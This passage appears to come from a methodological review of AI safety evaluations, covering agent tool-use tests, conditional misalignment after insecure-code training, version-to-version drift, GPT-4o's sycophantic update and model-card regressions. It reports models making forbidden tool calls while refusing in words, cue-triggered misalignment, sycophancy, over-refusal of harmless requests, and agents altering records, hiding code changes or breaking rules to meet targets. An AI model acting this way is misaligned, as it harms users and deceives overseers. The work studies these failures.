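The tool descriptions had the largest effect. In Llama, the AUC was 0.927 in conversation and 0.740 with the complete agent prompt. A conversational prompt of about the same length scored 0.916, so length was not the main cause. Developers usually describe tools in a structured, code-like format. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text raised the AUC to 0.885, while keeping the structure but replacing the meaningful words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776. The format therefore mattered more than the content,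 and the pattern was the same in a Qwen and a Mistral model.

Real agents receive tool descriptions in this structured format, so it belongs in the test even though it makes the items harder without changing their meaning. An evaluator who rewrote the descriptions as plain text to make the two settings more comparable would hide a real risk, just as deleting C tasks that involve memory management would. Pan and colleagues used the finding to build a safeguard that shows the model plain-text descriptions while it judges whether a request is safe, then restores the structured ones for the task. With this safeguard, average refusal of harmful requests across four models rose from 23.8% to 70.6%.

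### Counting failures in both directions

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) presents 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a conversational version and a version with tools. Of the requests that a model refused in conversation, the share that led to an unsafe tool call ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B.

This rate counts failures in only one direction and leaves out requests that a model answered in conversation but did not act on with tools. Both counts can be calculated from the published rates. The odds ratio for matched pairs is one count divided by the other, as in the first section's comparison of Python and C tasks.

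| Model | Safe only in conversation | Safe only with tools | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 150 | 36 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67 | 48 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 | 129 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 32 | 107 | 0.30 |
| Command R 7B | 25 | 110 | 0.23 |

By this measure, only the first two models are less safe with tools. This doesn't show that the other three are safer as agents, because "safe" means something different in each column. A model has to refuse in conversation, but with tools it only has to avoid a forbidden call, so a model that ignores the tools passes even if it gives a harmful answer in prose. Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The other 89% count as safe because it made no call.

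Chance also affects the rate that Gupta and colleagues report. Suppose a model refuses each request with a probability of 75%, whether or not it has tools. With tools, it will fail to refuse a quarter of the requests that it refused without them. Evaluators can measure this effect by giving the model each conversational request twice, ideally in different words, and comparing the results.

Gupta and colleagues say they cannot attribute the failures to tool access alone, because the versions with tools were also worded differently, naming the tools to use. Replacing the neutral system prompt with a safety reminder lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

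### Refusing in words while acting

A model can also refuse a request in its text and still make a forbidden tool call in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on requests for forbidden data or actions in six fields. Even with safety instructions in the system prompt, they found 219 runs in which the model made a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final text. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made such a call in 211 of the 266 runs (79%) where it refused in text. A grader that reads only the final text would mark all of these runs safe.

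Results also varied by field within agent work. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 98% of runs about human resources but only 49% of runs about managing computer systems. Claude did worse on computer systems than on finance (49% against 80%), while GPT-5.2 did better on computer systems (38% against 26%). Cartagena and Teixeira are therefore wrong, by their own results, when they write that no model reverses the order of difficulty of the six fields. One overall score for agent work would hide these differences, so each field needs its own test items.

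### Misbehaviour that appears only with a cue

Safe and unsafe settings can differ much less than chat and agent work do. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on insecure code. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model misbehave far beyond coding, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Developers can try to prevent this by mixing harmless conversations into the training data, and this appeared to work when the models were tested on standard questions.

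GPT-4o trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, which had nothing to do with code. When a system prompt instructed it to format its answers to the same questions as a Python string, as a coding task might, the rate rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% and 31.2%.

Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, had a similar result. Even after 10,000 harmless examples, models could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled a coding task. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. This also stopped the misbehaviour on standard tests, but prompts similar to the added statement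 brought the misbehaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own responses or including its reasoning reduced the problem without eliminating it.

Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up small-scale and artificial, but argue that it resembles real training in one important respect, because any bad examples that get into a developer's data are also mixed with many good ones. They also cite an earlier Anthropic paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. In it, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found misalignment that depended on context in a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard safety training method.

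Training may make a model misaligned even without bad examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models trained only on responses that were appropriate in their original context repeated the behaviour in contexts where it was inappropriate. Checking each training example for safety would not have prevented this. In tests on gender equality, the rate of misaligned responses rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% afterwards.

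### Domains that nobody sampled

DIF analysis can compare only the items in an evaluation. If those items are all conversations, the analysis cannot reveal a problem in agent tasks, whatever the anchors or matching score.

Suppose an evaluation tests only conversations, which make up a share w of a model's use, and the model responds safely in a share p of them. Without further assumptions, its overall safe rate could be anywhere from wp, if it always fails in the untested part, to wp + (1 − w), if it never fails there. With w = 0.8 and p = 0.99, the range is 79.2% to 99.2%. Testing more conversations makes the estimate of p more precise but leaves the range 20 percentage points wide.

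Even a small sample from the untested part makes the overall estimate much more precise. If the untested 20% consists of agent tasks and the model responds safely to 70 of 100 randomly chosen ones, the estimated overall safety rate is 0.792 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 93.2%, give or take about 2 points. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore usually add a few items from an untested domain before adding more to a domain that already has thousands.

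Records of how people use a model are the natural starting point for choosing domains, because they show which tools, system prompts, fields and languages are common, and in which combinations. But a sample in proportion to use would contain few rare and dangerous tasks, such as changing medical records. Evaluators can instead take a minimum number of items from every domain and weight the results by use to calculate an overall rate. They should also publish the rate for each domain, because a low weight can hide a severe failure in the overall rate.

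A domain also deserves priority for testing if the model learned new skills there but received little safety training, as Claude 4 did with tools. Kutasov and colleagues warn that developers are rapidly expanding the range of tasks they use to train skills, so older safety data may not carry over as well as before. Each new type of training task is a reason to consider a new test domain.

Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators can also use training records to design test questions. If a batch of data may contain bad examples, the evaluator can write each question in two versions, one ordinary and one that uses the format or subject of that batch. Outside evaluators rarely know what the training data contained, but they can try common formats, such as code templates and structured tool descriptions.

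A developer can estimate how far safety training carries over to new domains by leaving one domain out of the training, testing the model on that domain, and repeating this with others. Zhang and colleagues similarly left out each language in turn to test their statistical model. The result applies best to domains that resemble the ones left out, and it provides little evidence about failures that nobody has imagined.

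Finding those failures requires open-ended exploration. After newer models did better on the original blackmail tests, researchers explored a wide range of simulated workplaces in a follow-up published by Anthropic. They found four more types of failure, in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. Evaluators can then turn each failure into a set of test items and run them on every later version.

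## Outside studies of successive releases, 2023 to 2026

When a new version of a model scores differently from the old one, either the model has changed or the test works differently on the new version. The first well-known dispute over which had happened concerned GPT-4. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) ran the same tests on the March and June 2023 copies of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered customers.

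### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

One test had 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and the researchers labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of the questions in March and 5 in June. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak to the same questions, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78% to 31% over the same period. GPT-3.5 went from 2 answers to 8 on the plain questions, a small change that could be due to chance.

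Other results looked like a decline. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's responses that passed an online checker as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. In the first version of the paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou also reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

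Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, traced much of both declines to the tests. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code. Chat programs use these marks to display code neatly, but the checker could not run a response that contained them. In a later version of their own paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that with the extra text removed, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

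The prime-number test had a different fault. All 500 numbers in it were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor tested both versions on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always called a number prime, while the June version almost always called it composite. The March version listed the possible divisors without checking them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the paper showed a loss of capability.

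This goes slightly too far, because GPT-4 did lose some performance, though much less than the first figures suggested. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to their test, accuracy still fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. If half the numbers were prime and the results on primes stayed the same, the March version got about 70% of the composites right and the June version nearly all of them. A model that nearly always answered "composite" would score about 51%, but the March version's 84% is well above guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor may have found no such difference because they left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise. Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute part of the loss to the June version no longer reasoning step by step when asked to.

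In IRT terms, the difficulty of the items changed. When GPT-4's usual answer switched from "prime" to "composite", every prime became harder and every composite easier, regardless of any change in the model's mathematical ability. This is DIF between versions, whereas a change in the ability itself would be impact. A DIF analysis of the original 500 items would have flagged none of them, because they all shifted in the same direction. Detecting the shift required items whose correct answer was "composite".

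The formatting marks likewise made every programming item harder for a reason unrelated to programming skill. Whether that makes the items unfair depends on the test's purpose. A company whose software ran GPT-4's output directly would have seen real failures in June, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such changes can break products.

The 100 sensitive questions have the same weakness as the 500 primes, because the right response to all of them is to decline. A version that declines more requests of every kind will do better on such a test without being better at recognising danger. GPT-4 also declined more often elsewhere, and its response rate on 1,506 opinion-poll questions fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Declining to give an opinion may be reasonable, but this wider change means that the drop from 21 answers to 5 on the sensitive questions could reflect a general tendency to decline.

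Chen, Zaharia and Zou also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the same poll questions to measure how often its answers changed between runs. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version 7.0%, compared with 27% between the two versions. This check is still unusual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews outside studies of changes in deployed models and finds that none reports the smallest change it could detect.

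### Two generations of multimodal models

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, compared two generations of models that accept images as well as text. Twenty-six professional red teamers (people who try to provoke harmful responses) wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts were text only, and the other half made the same requests with the help of an image. The researchers gave all the prompts to four models and later to four successors.

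Human raters scored each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written it. Seventeen people rated the first generation and twelve the second, producing 82,256 ratings. For responses scored 1, they also noted whether the reply was a generic "default refusal", such as "I can't help with that".

The attack success rates in the table come from the researchers and closely match the share of ratings of 2 or higher. The other columns are calculated from the published counts of ratings.

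| Models | Attack success rate | Ratings of 3 or higher | Default refusals | Ratings of 2 or higher, excluding default refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15% → 13% | 63% → 0.4% | 52% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 6% → 8% | 13% → 1% | 12% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 53% → 43% | 2% → 1% | 64% → 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 27% | 31% → 40% | 56% → 56% |

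Ford and colleagues emphasise the first column, in which GPT and Claude got worse by 8 and 10 percentage points while Pixtral and Qwen improved by 7 and 5. The paper's main text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, at most 7% and 3%, which do not match the counts. Pixtral Large is bigger than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni belongs to a different product line from Qwen VL Plus, so neither pair is a simple update.

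### Refusals and harmful answers

A harm score of this kind combines two behaviours. If r is the share of default refusals and h is the harmful share of all other responses,

harm rate = (1 − r) × h.

For GPT-4o this gives an attack success rate of 0.37 × 0.52 = 19%, and for GPT-5 it gives 0.996 × 0.27 = 27%. GPT-5's rate was higher because it almost never gave a default refusal, even though its other responses were harmful only about half as often as GPT-4o's. Qwen's rate fell only because the newer model refused more often; its other responses were harmful just as often as before. The newer Claude model refused less often, and a larger share of its other responses were harmful. A developer would need a different remedy in each case, and the attack success rate alone does not show which one.

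The last column is also an imperfect comparison because its GPT-4o responses cover only the prompts GPT-4o didn't refuse, which may be unusually easy or hard to answer safely. A fairer comparison would use only prompts that neither version refused.

The count of default refusals is also narrow because it excludes responses in which a model declines and then explains why, or offers harmless help instead. The fall from 63% to 0.4% may therefore partly reflect a new style of declining. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave far fewer default refusals than GPT-4o or Qwen VL Plus, so Ford and colleagues' own counts do not support their claim that Claude's low harm scores are due to high refusal rates.

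GPT's apparent decline depends on what counts as harm. Ratings of 2, defined as minor or negligible harm, rose from 4% to 14%, while ratings of 3 or higher fell slightly. Raters disagreed most often over whether a response deserved a 1 or a 2, and entirely different people seem to have rated the two generations. If the second group gave 2s more readily, GPT-5 would look worse than it was. The study's statistical model adjusts for how strict each rater is, but it cannot distinguish a stricter group from a more harmful generation of models. Greater strictness alone would not explain why Pixtral and Qwen improved, but it could account for much of the rise in GPT's harm ratings. Asking the second group to rerate a sample of the older responses would have tested this.

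Newer models do not refuse less in every domain. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the harmless prompts about biological research in *RefusalBench* (2026). Refusal can also depend on how one reaches the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate a pseudo-scientific statement about the "genetic integrity" of ethnic groups. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web and in none through the API, the interface for software. Anyone who compared the old model on the web with a new one through the API could mistake this difference for an effect of the update.

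### Evidence for stability within families

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks, with two language models grading the responses, and measured over-refusal separately from unsafe responses to harmful prompts. They found both tendencies stable across generations of a model family, and suggest that a developer's approach to safety training matters more than a model's architecture or size.

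The main evidence comes from Llama and Qwen models on ToxiGen, a large set of hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups. The table shows over-refusal for three generations of each family on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 1.5 7B | Qwen 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.6% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
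| OR-Bench | 10.4% | 11.1% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| XSTest | 9.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| BOLD | 8.9% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Qwen's rates are always low, but Llama's vary between releases. On ToxiGen, Al Hasan and Biswas compare Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and omit the 17.1% rate for the release in between. They report the variance of Qwen's three ToxiGen figures (0.12) but not that of Llama's (about 31). They found no significant difference between the two families, relative to the variation within each, in over-refusal (p = 0.07) or unsafe responses (p = 0.14).

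The rate of unsafe responses on ToxiGen was stable at about 0.1% or less in all six models, but this is another case of saturation, where rates are too low to show much change between generations. On OR-Bench's harmful prompts, Qwen's rate fell from 4.3% to 0.2% over the three generations. The choice of grader mattered more than the generation on ToxiGen, where one grader marked 0.11% of Llama 3.1's responses to harmful prompts as unsafe and the other marked 1.12%.

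Other studies also found large changes within model families. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports how often models refused harmless tasks while playing a persona. On a task about offensive language, Llama2-13B wrongly refused 87% of the time, Llama3-8B did so 23% of the time, and later Llama models almost never refused.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compared four generations of Google's Gemma. On 400 fixed harmful prompts, the share of harmful responses was 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%. Mitra also ran an automated search for jailbreaks three times against each model, and the success rates followed a similar pattern, at 21%, 19%, 34% and 12%. Gemma 3 was worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, but with three runs per model the lowest possible p-value is 0.10. The models also grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so generation and size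 changed together. Comparing only two generations would have shown a decline in safety if they were Gemma 2 and 3, or a large improvement if they were Gemma 3 and 4.

The first version of Mitra's paper counted every response that was not a refusal as a successful attack. The revised version counts only harmful responses, which lowered most of the success rates to between a third and a half of their former level. The ranking of the four generations did not change.

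### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies by Ford and colleagues and by Al Hasan and Biswas barely overlap. Qwen is the only model family in both, and they tested different Qwen models. Ford and colleagues used prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, using tricks such as role play, and had people rate the harm. They included no set of harmless requests, so they could not measure over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas measured over-refusal on more than 200,000 harmless prompts, but they tested no GPT or Claude models, the two families whose attack success rates rose in Ford and colleagues' study.

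The two conclusions are also compatible. Al Hasan and Biswas claim that behaviour varies less within families than between them, and Ford and colleagues' results fit this claim well. Pixtral had the highest attack success rate in both generations, followed by Qwen, GPT and Claude. The rates changed by 5 to 10 points within families, while the families were up to 53 points apart. Applying Al Hasan and Biswas's statistical test to these eight rates gives p ≈ 0.005, which is stronger evidence than they found in their own data, though the calculation is rough because each family has only two models. Conversely, Llama's over-refusal rates are a clear example of drift between generations.

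A stable ranking of model families is little help in deciding whether to install an update. If a model's harm rate rises from 9% to 19%, its users face more risk even if it remains the safest of the four.

More recent tests of agents also differ on the direction of change. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, put nine pairs of older and newer models through 40 workplace scenarios in which breaking a rule helps to meet a target. The share of runs with serious misconduct fell in five pairs and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases, from 40% to 63% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20 and from 6% to 21% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. The same four language models graded the older and newer models, except that none graded its own runs. Including self-grades would have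 changed only 6 of 318 results, so a change of graders does not explain the increases.

By contrast, newer models were safer in *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents. It runs each version four times on the same combinations of task and agent software. Claude Opus 4.8 was never compromised on 227 combinations where Opus 4.6 had been compromised at least once, and the reverse was true on 7. GPT-5.6 Sol improved less over GPT-5.5. On the combinations where both GPT models failed at least once, the average share of compromised runs fell from 94% to 89%. The two studies tested different tasks and pairs of versions, so both results can be right.

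### What matching would add

None of these comparisons matches versions on overall safety, so they cannot separate a general change from one confined to certain prompts. In the multimodal study, for example, the attack success rate on text-only prompts fell from 30% for GPT-4o to 26% for GPT-5, but on prompts with images it rose from 9% to 27%. If each half of the test counts as a single item with discrimination a = 1, GPT-5 did 0.20 better on text and 1.32 worse on images on the θ scale.

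With the text prompts as anchors, GPT-5 is slightly safer overall and the image prompts have become 1.52 harder for it. With the image prompts as anchors, GPT-5 is much less safe overall and the text prompts have become 1.52 easier. Both accounts predict the same four percentages. Ford and colleagues' attack success rate averages over the text and image halves, so it counts the whole net change as a change in the model.

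Whether Llama 3 refuses harmless requests more or less often than Llama 2 also depends on the benchmark. Between the two versions, over-refusal fell by more than half on XSTest and BOLD, barely changed on OR-Bench and more than doubled on ToxiGen. To decide between these results, a researcher would need prompts known to work the same way in both versions, and neither study tried to find any.

Matching is also difficult because a comparison of two versions has only one model on each side. Running each version many times would at least show which prompts' responses changed more than the rest, and a paired test could then check whether those changes are larger than chance would produce.

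Without matching, researchers can still report changes by type of item, as Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) did in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*. They followed seven model families through three releases each and had every model write 100 programs for each of 119 tasks. In every family, the newest release produced more code that both worked and passed the security tests than the first release. But the overall improvement hid a decline in the newest models from OpenAI and Google, which were worse at avoiding certain memory and integer errors that their predecessors had handled.

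## Developers' own comparisons of a new version with the old

A developer can compare two versions more thoroughly than outside researchers can. It can run both on the same items before release, and it can hold the new version back if the results are bad. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that had done well in its tests but had to withdraw it within days. Google released a model that had done worse than its predecessor in automated safety tests, and argued that nearly all the apparent failures were grading errors or minor violations.

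### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that such behaviour can endanger users' mental health. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

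The update's results had generally looked good in offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets for skills such as mathematics and coding and for qualities such as personality. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide. Users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, in which a small number of people try the new version and the developer compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

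Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They worried mainly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

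The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it shared a flaw with the training. The update had introduced a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added that the update's combined changes seemed to have weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. But the A/B test also relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well on a test that measures approval. Briggs describes a similar problem, in which a bias that affects a whole test can't be detected from the test's own results, and in this case the outside evidence was the testers'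 unease.

OpenAI had also tested the update's ingredients one at a time. Better use of feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Small effects can add up even if the changes don't interact. If a model flatters users in 2% of conversations and each of three changes doubles the odds, any one change raises the rate to about 4%, which is easy to miss, but all three together raise it to 14%. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch, but none of its tests measured sycophancy, so they could not have shown such a jump.

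After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. It also promised a trial phase for volunteers, more weight for hands-on testing, and an explanation of known limitations with each update. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

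A sycophancy test should catch a repeat of this failure, but it won't catch a change in a property nobody thought to test. Similarly, an evaluation made up of conversations doesn't test how a model behaves in agent work. OpenAI's promise to block a launch on testers' impressions alone, even when A/B tests look good, is the one that could help with unforeseen problems. It is also the hardest to apply, because OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, or how strongly.

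Outsiders also cannot easily check whether OpenAI has kept its promise to test for sycophancy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on mental health, hallucinations and deceiving users, but none of the headings in its chapters on model safety, health and alignment mentions sycophancy. The company may run such a test without publishing the result, or report it under another name.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash and the false-positive explanation

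Google itself disclosed its regression in the *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), a short document published with the model. The card compares both the April preview and the final release with Gemini 2.0 Flash. All figures in the table are changes in percentage points. In the first three rows, a plus sign means that an automated grader found more violations of Google's content policies. In the last two, it means an improvement.

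| Automated test | Preview | Final release |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, text prompts | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Violations, image prompts | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Violations, several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Tone of refusals | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |

Google gives two reasons not to worry about the losses. First, it trained the new model to follow instructions more closely, so the model engages with prompts that earlier models may have refused by mistake. Second, its staff reviewed the flagged responses and found that nearly all the losses were either false positives or "not egregious". The milder violations were mostly sexually suggestive or hateful content that users had explicitly requested, often for creative work such as historical fiction.

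False positives alone do not explain a rise. If the grader makes errors at the same rates on both versions, the formula for grader error implies that

observed change = (TPR − FPR) × true change.

If the grader's error rates are the same for both versions, they make a real change look smaller, because TPR − FPR is at most 1. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, an observed rise of 8.7 points would mean a true rise of 10.9. False positives could account for the increase only if the grader erred more often on the new version's responses than on the old version's.

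That could well have happened. A grader that checks for policy violations will rarely flag a refusal, but it may flag a harmless answer to a sensitive question. If Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 30 more prompts in every 100 than its predecessor, all of them harmlessly, and the grader wrongly flagged 29% of those answers, the measured violation rate would rise by 8.7 percentage points. This would be DIF between versions, caused by the grader.

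The difference between the preview and the final release fits this account less well. About 90% of the gain in following instructions was already present in the preview, but more than half of the increase in text violations came afterwards. If willingness to answer were the only cause, we would expect the two to rise more closely together. The image results fit better, since about three-quarters of the increase was already present in the preview. These comparisons are rough because the instruction-following score does not directly measure how many prompts the model answers.

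Google's manual review could have shown whether the new version produces more real violations, but the card groups false positives, which are not violations, with violations that are "not egregious", which are real but mild. In a hypothetical test where both versions answer 1,000 prompts, the grader flags 100 of the old version's responses and 187 of the new one's. Reviewers then find that 50 of the old version's flags were false. If 137 of the new version's flags were also false, each version has 50 real violations. If only 94 were false, the new version has 93 real violations, nearly twice as many as the old one. Google's description would be accurate in both cases, as long as the real violations were mild.

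To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the share of false positives for each version separately, and the card gives neither. The review also covered only flagged content, so it could not find violations that the grader had missed.

The card has other gaps that make the size of the change hard to judge. It reports differences without the underlying rates, so a rise of 8.7 points could be from 1% to 9.7% or from 40% to 48.7%. On the θ scale, with a discrimination of 1, the first would be a loss of 2.4 and the second a loss of 0.35. Google says it expects some variation in these results but publishes no intervals or numbers of prompts. The text score also merges all six types of harm covered by the content policies, from child sexual abuse to bad medical advice.

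The best support for Google's account comes from separate tests that it calls assurance evaluations. Evaluators outside the development team ran these tests, using prompts that Google withholds from the model's developers so that they can't train for them. On content policies, including child safety, the evaluators found similar performance to Gemini 2.0 Flash. This makes a large decline in the most serious categories unlikely, although Google doesn't give a number for "similar".

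The published data therefore don't show whether the model got worse or the grader made more errors on the new version. Both probably contributed, since Google acknowledges that some of the violations were real, and a model that answers more borderline requests would give almost any grader more chances to flag a response wrongly.

### Regressions in the documents of 2026

More recent documents also report or reveal regressions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) is a model card in the same format as the 2025 one. Anthropic publishes longer documents, called system cards, for its larger models, and it notes a decline in one sensitive area in the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a report by outside testers, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

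| New version | Compared with | Separate results for | What got worse | Explanation or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | text, images, several languages combined | all three | mostly false positives or mild violations |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | text, images, several languages combined | unjustified refusals, slightly | mostly false positives or mild cases |
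| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | earlier Claude models | usage policy, user wellbeing, bias and integrity | conversations about suicide and self-harm | new system prompt on claude.ai |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, early variant | earlier pre-release models, such as GPT-6 Astra | set-ups with and without separate safety filters | refusals without the filters | updated variant that refused every request |

Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Flash on most measures. Violations fell by 3.9 points on text prompts and 2.6 points across languages, and did not change on image prompts. The only apparent regression was 0.8 points on unjustified refusals, which Google DeepMind labels "non-egregious". Both Google cards report changes from the older model on newly revised tests, which implies that Google ran both versions on the same tests. That is the most important requirement for a fair comparison, and many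 outside studies can't meet it because the old version is no longer available. The 2026 card, like the 2025 one, gives no intervals for these changes.

It also gives a single figure for all languages. If the test covers ten languages with equal weight, an average improvement of 2.6 points could result from one language getting 10 points worse while the other nine improve by 4 points each. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between English and another language can differ greatly between models, so this possibility is worth ruling out.

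Google DeepMind repeats its explanation from 2025 that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious, though this time no violation rate had risen. The same sentence is in Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. The 2025 card did add details specific to its model, but the sentence appears with both good and bad results, so it is weak evidence about any single release.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 generally performed much like earlier models on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. But some responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had got worse, and some areas of child safety had room for improvement. Separate results matter because an overall safety score might not have shown the decline.

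Anthropic says that it largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. OpenAI also changed GPT-4o's system prompt before it restored the old version. A new system prompt can go live within hours, but it only helps in products that use it. Developers who build their own products on the model write their own system prompts, and an earlier Claude model gave different answers on the web and through the API. The model with the new prompt and the model without it are therefore different versions, and evaluators need to test both.

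### Faults hidden behind a second safeguard

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. The released model can refuse a request, and OpenAI also uses separate programs, called classifiers, that can block dangerous biological content. SecureBio tested the model with the classifiers on and off, using a benchmark of requests for help evading biosecurity screening.

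The early variant rarely refused such requests with the classifiers off, whereas earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused them in the same condition. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations a week later. OpenAI provided a variant that refused every request on the benchmark, and it released the model on 17 November. All the variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

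A comparison of the complete products would therefore have found no regression. Both versions would have scored 100%, an extreme case of saturation. But the early variant relied on one layer where its predecessor had two. If the classifiers miss 2% of dangerous requests and the model itself refuses 95% of whatever reaches it, 0.1% of requests succeed. If the model never refuses, 2% succeed, which is twenty times as many. (This assumes that the two layers fail independently. In practice, a cleverly disguised request may get past both.)

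According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Comparing two Fable releases in these fields therefore measures the model and its safeguards together. If the safeguards improve while the underlying model becomes less safe, the comparison may show no change.

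### When the test changes too

Developers have good reason to revise their tests, since attackers find new methods and old items become too easy. But if both the model and the test have changed, a reader can't compare the new score with last year's. Anthropic updated its tests on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats. Google warns in both cards that, because it has improved its evaluations, the results are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

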